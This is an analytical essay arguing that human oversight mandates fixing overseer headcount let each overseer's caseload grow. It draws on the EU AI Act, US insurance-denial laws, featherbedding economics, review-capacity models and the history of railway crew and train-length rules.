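# Why headcount-based human oversight mandates invite rising volume per overseer

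## What a headcount rule requires and what it leaves open

A human oversight mandate is a legal rule that lets an activity go ahead only if a person is present at it, approves it or answers for it. Such mandates are older than software: a rule may require two crew members on a train, or a named compliance officer in a bank. More recently legislators have applied them to decisions that computers make or recommend. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa all enforce some version, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

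Every mandate assigns people to a counted unit, such as a train, a site, a firm, an AI system or a single decision. The overseer is the person whose presence, review or signature the rule requires. Volume per overseer is the output, or the number of decisions, that one overseer covers in a given period. Mandates differ in how much of this they specify, and they take four main forms.

- A headcount rule requires a stated number of people for each counted unit, whatever the amount of work. Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, a firm may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system (software that recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces) until "at least two natural persons" have separately verified it. That fixes the number of people per match. It leaves free how long each of them looks, and how many matches the same pair confirms in a day.
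- A ratio rule makes required staff rise in proportion to volume. Under US aviation regulations an airliner with more than 100 seats needs two flight attendants, plus one more for each further 50 seats or part of 50. The airline cannot spread its attendants more thinly than that, though the ratio by itself does not settle what they do on board.
- A minimum-time rule sets the least time an overseer must spend on each item. US laboratory regulations come close to one. A person who screens cervical smears may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and the cap shrinks in proportion for anyone who screens for less than eight hours, which works out at an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. A laboratory with more slides has to find more people, but an individual slide can still get a glance.
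- A required-result rule names an outcome and leaves the means open. Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Staff numbers and time per item are both free, as long as the result follows.

Real statutes mix these forms, as Article 14 does. A rule's effect also depends on the size of the unit it counts. A rule that sets a number of overseers per bank requires no more of them when the bank's business doubles. If the rule instead counts single decisions, twice as many decisions need twice as many signatures, and a firm that wants to keep the same staff has to get each signature faster.

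### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, mostly concerns the product. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret and overrule the output, and stop the system. An overseer could have all of these abilities and still have to clear four hundred files in a day.

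Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. Competence and training belong to the person and authority to the post, so none of them changes when the caseload doubles. Support might change, since an overseer without enough time or colleagues arguably lacks it, but neither article defines the word. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it puts the provider's oversight measures into practice. That freedom appears to include deciding how many cases to give each overseer.

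Neither article caps the volume of outputs one person may review, but two provisions could limit it indirectly. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and a very high caseload is plausibly part of that context. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions limited each reviewer to, for example, sixty outputs a day, the deployer would find the limit hard to ignore, but neither article requires providers to set one.

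Official guidance has not filled the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, last revised in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The agency concedes that human intervention in every action is often impossible because a system handles so many. For high-risk uses, it still usually recommends that a person validate each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". The guide sets no case limit or minimum review time, so deployers who follow it cannot tell from it how much volume would make the recommended review worthless.

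The European Commission is still developing its guidance. Its draft guidelines of May 2026, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises, cover which systems count as high-risk, and under them adding a human does not take a system out of that category. The European Office of Cyprus, in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, listed further Commission guidelines planned for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. In November 2026 the Commission also opened a consultation, announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, on a questionnaire that certain deployers must complete before they start using a high-risk system. The underlying Article 27 requires them to describe how often they intend to use the system and how they will carry out human oversight. Together, those two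 answers would come close to revealing the volume per overseer, but the duty is only to describe it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them after technical standards and national authorities had both fallen behind schedule. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone and moves their dates:

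| Systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk by use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also narrows the Act's reach somewhat. It moves machinery to a list of products to which Article 14 does not directly apply, and it lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for other products where sectoral law already protects people equally well. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption matters for volume because a private firm that runs ten times as many cases through an old system has not obviously changed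 the system's design.

### State laws on insurance denials

In the United States, the clearest recent mandates apply to health insurers that use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let an algorithm deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

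This is a headcount rule that requires one qualified person for each denial. The list of things to consider implies some work per case, but the bill sets no minimum time and no maximum number of cases per physician. The section of the health code that the bill amended already gave insurers at most five business days for an ordinary decision and 72 hours for an urgent one. Those deadlines protect patients from waiting, but they also give an insurer with a backlog and a fixed number of reviewers a legal reason to speed the reviewers up.

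Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, specifies the reviewer's duties in more detail. A medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This bill too sets no limit on how many denials each director may review.

### What the overseer is for

Supporters of these mandates want different things from them. One purpose is to catch errors before they do harm. Another is to make someone accountable for the errors that get through. A third is to keep jobs, which unions tend to say more openly than legislators do.

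A single rule can serve one of these and fail another. Suppose an insurer employs one physician, eight hours a day, to sign denials. At 40 denials a day, the physician has twelve minutes for each, and at 960, thirty seconds. At either volume there is one job, and a patient or a court knows whom to ask because the physician signs every denial, although it is doubtful how much blame the physician deserves for a file seen for thirty seconds. At the higher volume, the physician is presumably much less likely to catch a wrong denial. A rule could also protect many jobs and catch few errors if it kept people at posts where they had nothing useful to check.

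*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the fullest account of these purposes, distinguishing nine roles for the human. They include correcting errors, bearing accountability, preserving employment (the "warm body" role) and adding friction, which means slowing an automated process down. Friction depends on pace more than any other role does, since a reviewer who keeps up with the machine doesn't slow it down.

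Crootof and colleagues argue more broadly that law already shapes the place of humans in automated decisions, in ways that nobody planned as a whole. Some rules require a human, some prohibit one, and others, such as liability rules, raise or lower the cost of having one. A human and a machine working together make a system with problems of its own, they argue, and regulators should regulate that system. Legislators who worry about what algorithms cannot do tend instead to fall into what the paper calls the MABA-MABA trap, after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They add a human to supply the missing strengths and assume that the combination will have the virtues of both. Crootof and colleagues use the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate such systems.

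They also observe that regulators usually picture the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision. They criticise this picture, though they adopt it for the sake of argument. It may explain why so many of these texts don't mention workload. Workload depends on all the decisions taken together, so anyone who drafts a rule with a single decision in mind will overlook it.

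Green's criticism of oversight mandates is harsher. The evidence Green reviews suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. As a result, the policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. If Green is right, volume is only part of the problem. An overseer who defers to the algorithm with twelve minutes per file is unlikely to do better with thirty seconds, but limiting the number of files would not stop the deference either.

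### The thesis and the main objection

The thesis is that volume per overseer tends to rise under a rule that fixes the number of overseers per counted unit but does not limit each overseer's work, because a firm can raise its output without hiring more overseers. The number of jobs the rule guarantees does not grow with output. Liability and inspection can slow the rise in volume, but they stop it only where they apply to workload itself.

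A lawyer can object that few modern mandates are pure headcount rules. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and an overseer with two seconds per case is not overseeing effectively. On this reading, the Act already limits workload without giving a number, just as a duty to drive with due care limits speed on a road with no posted limit.

This is a respectable reading of the text, and a court could well adopt it, but compliance with it is hard to test. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist (the overseer has had training, there is a stop button), which is cheap but may miss whether the oversight works. Or researchers can run an experiment that counts the errors overseers catch while monitoring the system for a set period. Only the experiment would reveal an overload, and only if it ran at the pace of the real job. It is also expensive, and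 its results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Until there are concrete standards, they warn, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and a firm can justify its arrangements after the fact as the best possible.

The Spanish guide recommends something like the experiment, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to find out whether overseers notice. But AESIA confines the mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real one, and it does not require the test to reproduce the daily caseload. Some firms treat Article 26(2), which requires a result, as if it were a headcount rule. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, compliance teams "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough", though this is a practitioner's impression and not a survey finding. Firms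 can go on reading the rule this way until an inspector or a court measures what their overseers catch at the volume they handle.

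## Why extra volume adds no oversight cost under a headcount rule

Suppose a rule requires a firm to employ N overseers at a yearly wage of w each, and the firm handles Q items a year, such as loan files or insurance claims. The firm pays wN a year for oversight regardless of Q, so overseeing one more item adds nothing to the bill. The average oversight cost per item is wN/Q, which falls as Q rises.

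Take a firm with one overseer, who earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year. At 20,000 items a year, oversight costs $5 an item, and the overseer has an average of six minutes for each. If the firm grows to 2 million items and keeps the same overseer, the cost per item falls to 5 cents and the time to 3.6 seconds. Both fall together because the firm still pays $50 for an hour of the overseer's attention, but each item gets a hundredth as much of it.

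Under a ratio rule of r items per overseer, the firm needs Q/r overseers, rounded up, and one more item adds w/r to oversight cost on average. With r set at 20,000, a firm handling 2 million items needs 100 overseers, pays them $10 million and still spends $5 an item. The cost rises in steps, since item 20,001 requires a second overseer at $100,000 and the next 19,999 items add no oversight cost. A small firm just below a step has a reason to stop growing, but one more overseer makes little difference to a firm that already has a hundred.

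A minimum-time rule gives nearly the same result. If each item needs at least m minutes and an overseer works H hours a year, one overseer can complete at most 60H/m items. The firm therefore needs Qm/60H overseers, and each extra item adds wm/60H to its costs. At six minutes and 2,000 hours, that is again $5. A firm can get round a ratio rule by hiring its 100 overseers, letting them glance at each file and giving them other work for the rest of the day. It can't do that under a minimum-time rule, but it can lengthen the working year. If each overseer works 2,500 hours for the same salary, the cost per item falls to $4.

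| Rule | Overseers required at 20,000 items | Overseers required at 2 million items | Required cost per item at 2 million | Required cost of one more item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Headcount: one overseer per firm | 1 | 1 | 5 cents | $0 |
| Ratio: one overseer per 20,000 items | 1 | 100 | $5 | $5 on average |
| Minimum time: six minutes per item | 1 | 100 | $5 | $5 |

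The algebra changes a little when the rule requires an overseer for each decision, as in California's rule on insurance denials. The firm needs another overseer only when the existing one has no time left to sign. If a bare signature takes three seconds, one person can sign 2.4 million decisions a year. In a firm that asks only for a signature, the rule works like a three-second minimum review time, at a cost of about 4 cents an item.

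The zero in the table covers only the oversight that the law requires. The firm still has to produce each extra item, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that AI suppliers often charge by use. In its model, each additional unit of AI costs the firm a fixed amount. Checking an item properly also takes work, even if nobody has to pay for it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial document work through four AI models and estimated how much of the output a person would still have to check to keep remaining errors to 1%. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, a person would have to check all of it, because they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, although the remaining errors then exceeded the limit in 3 of 20 configurations.

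This test was small and used mostly synthetic documents, which were cleaner than real ones. But if the 49% figure held for the firm in the example, and each check took six minutes, the firm would need 49 overseers for its 2 million items. Better software would have halved the work of review, but the headcount rule would still require one overseer.

### In what sense the rule invites volume

Firms have a reason to grow with or without a headcount rule. A firm under no rule also pays nothing in mandatory oversight for its next item, and it wants that item because it brings in more than it costs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which automation gets cheaper with computing power while the cost of checking stays tied to human time. They conclude, without assuming a mandate, that it becomes rational for individual firms to deploy systems whose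 work nobody has verified, even as the risks to everyone else build up.

Under a headcount rule, the next item costs the same as it would with no rule and $5 less than it would under a ratio rule. The word "invite" refers to this $5 difference, and also to the advantage for whichever firm can spread the required wage, a fixed cost, over the most items.

How much volume a ratio rule would hold back depends on whether the firm can pass the $5 on to its customers. It may also matter whether the rule binds. A rule binds if the firm would employ fewer overseers without it; otherwise it is slack. Suppose the firm with 2 million items finds that each of its first twenty reviewers prevents $150,000 a year in refunds and lawsuits. It will hire all twenty at $100,000 each, so a rule that requires only one is slack. Extra volume then does carry an oversight cost, but one the firm has chosen to pay.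 A firm that sees no such benefit employs one overseer at any volume, and this is presumably the kind of firm legislators had in mind.

### Featherbedding

Economists have long studied rules like this, mostly in union contracts. "Featherbedding" means requiring an employer to pay for labour that production does not need. The standard example is the fireman, who shovelled coal on steam locomotives. Railway contracts kept the job after diesel engines made it unnecessary. *Competition, work rules and productivity* (Bridgman, 2015) gives other examples. Iron ore mines in Minnesota had to employ at least one worker in each of nearly 30 job categories, however much ore they dug. When ports on the US Pacific coast began to pour grain into ships instead of loading it in bags, work rules required a gang of longshoremen to watch the pouring.

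Bridgman models such rules as a fixed labour cost. A firm with n workers produces

y = An − κ

where A is output per worker and κ (kappa) is the output lost to workers whom the rules keep idle. To produce y, the firm therefore needs y/A productive workers and κ/A idle ones. The wage bill for the idle workers, wκ/A, does not depend on output, and it plays the same part as wN above. The model's firm is a monopoly, and the price that maximises its profit is

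p = w / [A(1 − ρ)]

where 1/ρ is the elasticity of demand, or roughly the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. There is no κ in this formula. As long as the firm can afford to stay open, it charges the same price and sells the same quantity with the work rule as without it.

In Bridgman's model, at a given wage, a fixed number of required jobs does not push an established monopoly to produce more, but a ratio rule would make it produce less. This supports the modest reading of "invite", that a headcount rule does not restrain volume, over the stronger reading, that it pushes volume up. Suppose each item costs the firm $10 apart from oversight and the elasticity of demand is 2, so that the firm charges double its marginal cost, or $20. A headcount rule leaves the price at $20. A ratio rule that adds $5 per item raises the marginal cost to $15 and the price to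 $30, which makes sales 56% lower than under the headcount rule.

Bridgman asks why workers would want wasteful rules when they could ask for higher wages. Higher wages alone raise the price of the product, which reduces sales and so employment. A fixed number of jobs takes part of the firm's profit without raising the price, much as a club can charge an entrance fee on top of the price of each drink. The union in the model therefore gets both more pay and more jobs, but only while there is profit to take. When foreign competitors undercut the firm, the work rules have to loosen. This is roughly what happened in Minnesota after Brazilian ore reached the US market. The number of job categories fell below ten and labour productivity nearly doubled. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, attributes most of the gains to changes in work practices, which reduced overstaffing and kept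 the equipment running more of the time.

The comparison with oversight is limited because the fireman on a diesel train had nothing to do, however heavy the train, so the rule wasted the same amount of labour at any output. An overseer has to catch errors, and has less time to check each item as volume grows. An oversight rule can therefore start out useful and turn into featherbedding as the firm expands.

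Unions that wanted to protect jobs did not always rely on headcount alone. On the Pacific docks, their rules also limited the sling load, the amount of cargo a crane lifts at once. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), the text of a deal in which the longshoremen gave up many restrictions in return for payments and guarantees, mentions sling loads alongside gang sizes and manning scales. The deal did not remove the limit entirely. In questions and answers on the deal, which the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) has put online, the employers explained that gangs would handle larger loads "by adding men or machines" and that the new freedom was "tied to manning". Both sides evidently understood that a fixed gang with an unlimited sling load would have protected much less work, though the employers could still add machines instead of men.

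### Scale and mergers

A fixed oversight bill also sets a smallest size at which an activity pays. Suppose each item earns the firm $1 before the cost of oversight. With one required overseer at $100,000, the firm loses money until it handles 100,000 items a year, and at that volume the overseer has 72 seconds for each. A firm that would have been content with 20,000 items, and could have had each one checked for six minutes, has to grow or close. Here the headcount rule comes closest to pushing volume up and not merely letting it rise. (A ratio rule of 20,000 items per overseer would close the firm at any size, since it would lose $4 on every item.)

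The same applies to mergers. If two firms with 20,000 items each combine under a rule that requires one overseer per firm, the merged firm can dismiss one of its two overseers and save $100,000 a year. The remaining overseer then has three minutes per item instead of six. Under the ratio rule, the merged firm still needs two overseers, so it saves nothing on oversight.

The best evidence that staffing requirements favor larger organizations comes from banks. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used ten years of surveys in which US community banks estimated the share of their spending that went to regulatory compliance. Depending on the year, compliance accounted for 11% to 15.5% of personnel costs in the smallest quarter of banks and 5.6% to 9.6% in the largest quarter. The gap was statistically significant in every year from 2015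 to 2024.

These figures are the banks' own estimates. Only about one bank in ten answered, and bankers who dislike regulation have some reason to estimate high. The figures also cover all compliance work, much of which no headcount rule requires. The number of commercial banks in the United States fell from 5,338 to 3,914 over the same period, and Siems writes that the burden has "potentially accelerated" consolidation. The surveys do not show how much of the fall is due to the burden.

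A simulation by the Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, is closer to a pure headcount rule. Its economists took the 2012 accounts of about 5,400 community banks and subtracted the salary of extra compliance staff, at $70,000 in rural areas and $90,000 in cities. Among banks with less than $50 million in assets, one extra employee reduced the median return on assets (yearly profit as a share of everything the bank owns) by about 0.23 percentage points, and two pushed a further 33% of the banks into loss. At a bank with $1 billion in assets, the same $90,000 employee would reduce the return by less than 0.01 points. The economists ignored the tax a bank saves when its costs rise, so the true effect would be somewhat smaller, but the tax savings could not close such a large gap between small and large banks.

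### When volume overtakes the capacity to review

Costs explain why a firm can let volume rise without paying for more oversight. They do not say at what point the oversight stops being real. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a simple condition for this. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Review can be substantive only if

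V × L ≤ C

In the running example, C is 2,000 hours. If a proper review takes six minutes (L), V can be at most 20,000 items. At 2 million items, the overseer has 1% of the time needed, so they either let 99% of the items through unread, read every item far too quickly, or do some of both.

Naito adds that an institution sees only the errors it catches. Suppose 2% of items contain an error and a six-minute review finds 80% of them. At 20,000 items there are 400 errors, of which the overseer catches 320 and misses 80. At 2 million items there are 40,000 errors. If the overseer reviews 20,000 items properly and approves the rest without review, they still catch 320 errors but miss 39,680. A manager who looked only at the number of errors caught each year would see no change.

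The condition also yields a date. Call V × L the load, and suppose it grows at a compound yearly rate g, while capacity starts at s times the load and then grows by a fixed amount each year, equal to a fraction a of its starting level. Load overtakes capacity at the time t* that satisfies

t* = [ln(s) + ln(1 + at*)] / ln(1 + g)

A headcount rule never requires a firm to add capacity, so for a firm that does only what the rule demands, a = 0 and the formula reduces to ln(s)/ln(1 + g). If load grows 30% a year and the firm starts with twice the capacity it needs, that capacity lasts 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original capacity every year extends this to 3.9 years. Even a tool that permanently cut the load by 95% would delay the shortfall by only 11.4 years. Spare capacity enters the formula through a logarithm, so increasing it adds little time against compound growth, whereas slowing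 the growth adds a good deal. At 15% growth a year, the same starting capacity would last five years with no new hires.

Capacity keeps up only if it compounds at least as fast as the load, L. A ratio rule makes capacity grow with the number of items, but not with L. If each item also takes longer to review every year, perhaps because AI makes the documents longer or their origin harder to establish, capacity under a fixed ratio falls behind too. Naito observes that oversight mandates such as Article 14 specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity is to keep pace, and favors limiting the flow of submissions instead.

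Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured L or C for the institutions it describes. The 2.6-year figure follows from an assumed growth rate and is not a forecast for any particular firm. The argument also covers only settings where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and where generative AI lets outsiders multiply their submissions with little effort. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its own caseload and better supervision may keep up with it.

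That exemption covers many of the firms in this debate. A bank decides how many loans to process, and the operator of a driverless fleet decides how many cars to send out. The inequality still holds for them, because a file takes the same time to review wherever it came from. But their load won't necessarily keep growing, because a firm that controls its caseload could stop at the limit. Whether it does depends on the cost of stopping, and under a headcount rule a firm that stops gives up revenue and saves nothing on oversight. Such a firm would exceed the limit only because of economic pressure, which *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), an earlier paper by Naito, also cites as the force that drives output past the human ceiling.

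### Where the incentive is weak

A firm that already serves everyone who wants its product gains nothing from cheap oversight of extra items, because it has no extra items to process. A specialist insurer with 30,000 members, for example, receives roughly the claims that 30,000 people generate. It can still raise its volume per overseer by merging with another insurer, or by cutting overseers if it employs more than the rule requires, but not by attracting new customers.

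An overseer may also have time to spare. If the firm in the example started with 5,000 items, six-minute reviews would fill only 500 of the overseer's 2,000 hours. Volume could quadruple before the overseer had to rush, and that increase would be a gain in efficiency. A high volume per overseer is therefore not evidence of poor oversight unless we know how long a proper review takes. But if volume grew 30% a year, the spare time would run out in 5.3 years.

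Finally, some tasks can't be sped up. A conductor on a four-hour freight run is occupied for all four hours, so the railway can't fit in a second run during that time. For work like this, a headcount rule acts as a minimum-time rule, and more runs require more conductors. To move more freight per conductor, the railway has to put more freight on each train.

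## Enlarging the unit the rule counts: crew rules and longer trains

A crew rule fixes the number of people on each train but lets the railway decide how long the train is. Suppose 7,000 freight cars have to cross a state every day, and the law requires six people per train. The railway can comply by running 100 trains of 70 cars with 600 crew members, or 50 trains of 140 cars with 300. With the longer trains, each crew member covers twice as many cars.

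A limit on train length stops a railway from running ever longer trains to reduce the crew it needs. If a railway has F cars to move, with at most L cars and at least c people on each train, it needs at least cF/L crew members. The table assumes that a railway free to choose would run 140-car trains with crews of two.

| Law in force | Cars per train | Trains | Crew members | Cars per crew member |
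|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 140 | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Crew of six only | 140 | 50 | 300 | 23 |
| Limit of 70 cars only | 70 | 100 | 200 | 35 |
| Both | 70 | 100 | 600 | 12 |

The two laws together work as a ratio rule of about one person for every 12 cars.

### Full-crew laws and train limits

Early in the twentieth century, American states passed laws of both kinds. Arkansas's "full-crew" law of 1907 required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on any freight train of more than 25 cars, if the railway's line was longer than 50 miles. The requirement did not increase with further cars, so a train of 160 cars needed the same six people as a train of 26. According to Garrett's *The Administration of the "Full-Crew" Laws in the United States*, the movement for such laws came mainly from a union, the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen. Garrett lists 22 states, including Arizona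 and Arkansas. Opponents called the laws "excess-crew" laws.

Limits on train length were much rarer. Arizona's 1912 law allowed at most 14 cars on a passenger train and 70 on a freight train. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court counted 164 bills on train length in state legislatures since 1920. Only three had passed, in Nevada, Louisiana and Oklahoma, and courts had struck down the Nevada and Louisiana laws before they took effect in practice.

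Because of Arizona's limit, the Southern Pacific railway ran 4,304 more freight trains in the state in 1938 than it would otherwise have needed, an increase of 30%. At five people to a train, that would be about 21,500 extra crew places in one year. On a comparable route through Utah and Nevada, where the railway could choose how long its trains were, between 66% and 85% of its freight trains had more than 70 cars.

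### What the Supreme Court allowed

Arizona sued the Southern Pacific in 1940 over two trains that exceeded the limit. The railway admitted running them but argued that the law violated the commerce clause of the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long read the clause as also barring states from seriously obstructing that trade where Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court therefore weighed the burden on the railways against the gain in safety.

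Railways had to break up long trains before they entered Arizona and reassemble them after they left, and the state's limit on train length in effect governed traffic as far east as El Paso, Texas. The limit cost the two railways that crossed the state about $1 million a year.

The limit's safety benefit was doubtful. The main danger of a long train is slack action, the free play between loosely coupled cars, which adds up along the train and can throw people about at the rear. But shorter trains mean more trains, and so more collisions between trains and with motor vehicles at road crossings. The trial court found that these extra accidents outweighed any reduction in jolts, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding and struck down the limit.

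Arizona had relied on earlier decisions that upheld full-crew laws. The Supreme Court distinguished them because an extra brakeman costs the railway money but does not delay the train. The railway could pick up the additional crew at one border and drop them off at the other, with "no wasted use of facilities". This distinction makes sense if the concern is interstate trade. For jobs, it meant that a state could still set the crew size on an interstate train but could no longer limit the number of cars.

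The railways later challenged the full-crew laws too. They argued that Arkansas's crew of six was featherbedding, since it still included a fireman. A federal district court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1968. The evidence was mixed. An arbitration board had concluded that railways could do without firemen in most cases, but it had also rejected the charge that firemen did no useful work. Accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966, while crews were shrinking. The Court held that how much to pay for additional safety was a policy question for legislatures.

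Arkansas and the unions defended the law by citing the growing size and speed of trains as a reason to keep six people on board. That would have been a better argument for a crew that grew with the train, but Arkansas did not require larger crews as trains grew beyond 25 cars.

### Whether unions wanted length limits to protect jobs

The trainmen's union wanted limits on train length. In August 1937 its officers met in Cleveland and urged Congress to pass the "train-limit bill" before it adjourned, according to the Congressional Record (1937). The bill would have limited trains to 70 cars nationwide. It passed the Senate, but a House committee never sent it to the floor.

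The public case for the bill was about injuries, as Justice Hugo Black explained in his dissent from the 1945 decision. Railway employees had always maintained that longer trains made slack action more dangerous, and a Senate committee unanimously agreed after long hearings. The committee reported 6,351 injuries to railway employees on duty in 1935 alone. Black thought that the supposed burden on commerce was a matter of money, and that legislators should decide whether the money was worth spending.

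Length limits also created work, and the union almost certainly knew it. The Supreme Court listed extra manpower among the costs of Arizona's law. In 1942 the federal railway regulator suspended the state limits for the duration of the war, citing the need to "save manpower" among other aims. The union had also led the campaign for full-crew laws, which protect more jobs when trains are short.

This evidence of motive is circumstantial. The 1937 petition gives no reasons, and the railway evidence is weaker than that from the Pacific docks, where employers said outright that larger sling loads were tied to manning. The workers rode at the back of long trains and their jobs depended on the number of trains, so safety and employment were both good reasons to want a limit. Critics of today's crew rules are less charitable. The Heritage Foundation's *Railroads and Regulation* describes a proposed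 ban on one-person crews as a "misguided" attempt to protect jobs, though it calls the impulse understandable.

### The federal two-person rule

Crews across the country fell below six despite full-crew laws. The average crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the majority opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Part of the decline goes back to 1963, when Congress forced the unions and the railways into arbitration. The process eventually let companies cut their payrolls while protecting the workers who already held the jobs, according to SMART-TD's *Lac Megantic adds voices on crew size issue*. The two people left on a typical freight train are the engineer, who drives it, and the conductor, who leads the crew and is responsible for the cars.

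No federal regulation set a minimum crew until 2024, when the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, made two the default. Smaller railways may continue one-person operations they had already run for two years, and may start new ones if they carry no hazardous materials. They must notify the agency and adopt certain safety measures. The largest railways, known as Class I, need the agency's approval for a one-person crew and must show that it would be at least as safe as a crew of two. The rule doesn't cover remote-controlled trains or some tourist and passenger trains.

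A railway that applies for approval to run trains with one-person crews must state the maximum number of cars and the tonnage it plans to run, so the FRA considers train size before it grants approval. The rule sets no maximum train size for two-person crews.

Train length was nevertheless one of the FRA's reasons for the rule. Some freight trains now approach three miles, which the agency said adds "complexity and safety challenges", and it wanted railways to be careful about reducing crews further. Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule in court. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that longer trains and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022 were reasonable grounds for caution.

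Judge Branch, who dissented, objected that the agency had not explained how longer trains increased the risk or why more crew members would reduce it. The agency's evidence on length was also old, from a report with data up to 2017. And if length is a reason to keep a second person on board, it also seems to be a reason to put a third on the longest trains, but the rule requires two at any length.

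The judges also disagreed about what the rule costs, which depends on whether it constrains railways that already use crews of two. The FRA estimated the cost at $6.6 million over ten years and included no wages for second crew members, because those railways would not have to hire anyone. Branch replied that without the rule they could move to crews of one, so the second person's wages were a cost of the rule. The largest railways all use at least two people on their main lines, but two of them joined the lawsuit, which suggests that they expect the rule to constrain them sooner or later.

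### How much more each worker moves

The FRA relied on *Rail Safety* (2019), a report by the GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that average train length grew by about 25% between 2008 and 2017 at two Class I railways, from roughly 6,000 to 7,500 feet at one and from 4,900 to 6,100 feet at the other. These two carried only about 6% of Class I traffic, and the GAO warned that they did not represent the rest.

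Figures for all seven Class I railways show a smaller change. The average number of cars per train rose by 3%, from 71.0 to 73.2, and the average weight by 10%, from 5,978 to 6,577 tons. With a crew of two, the weight per person rose from about 2,990 to 3,290 tons. Most of the increase in weight came from heavier cars rather than additional ones.

Trains seem to have grown faster after 2017, although the FRA had not cited evidence that they were getting longer. *Long Freight Trains* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, counted cars on the four largest railways' "through" trains. These run between major yards, and the category excludes local trains and those that carry a single commodity. The average stayed fairly stable from 2005 to 2018, then climbed to 89 cars in 2021 and fell to 77 in 2022.

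The National Academies found that the four railways cut the number of employees who work on trains by 23% between 2018 and 2022. Over the same period, gross ton-miles (the weight moved multiplied by the distance) per employee rose by 15%.

These two figures also show what happened to traffic. Take 100 employees in 2018 who each moved one unit of traffic. By 2022 there were 77, who moved 1.15 units each, or about 88.6 units in all, so traffic had fallen by about 11%. At the old volume per worker, the remaining traffic would have required about 89 employees. Falling traffic therefore accounts for roughly half of the 23 lost jobs, and higher volume per worker for the other half. (The split depends slightly on which change one takes first. The other order puts the share due to volume per worker at 57%.)

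Longer and heavier trains are the most likely source of that extra volume. Train employees' annual mileage reportedly did not increase. If it stayed constant and crews stayed at two, ton-miles per worker could rise only through heavier trains.

### Whether crew rules made trains longer

The federal crew rule cannot have caused any of this. It took effect in June 2024, after the period all these figures cover, and two-person crews had been normal since the 1990s. State laws or union contracts may have had a similar effect before 2024 by keeping crews from shrinking further, but the employment and length figures are not enough to separate their influence from that of everything else that changed.

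Much else did change. Officials at all seven Class I railways told the GAO that they ran longer trains to become more efficient, citing fuel and the number of crews. Competition from trucks gave the railways a reason to cut costs. Radio-controlled locomotives placed along the train made longer trains easier to handle, and longer sidings gave them room to pass each other.

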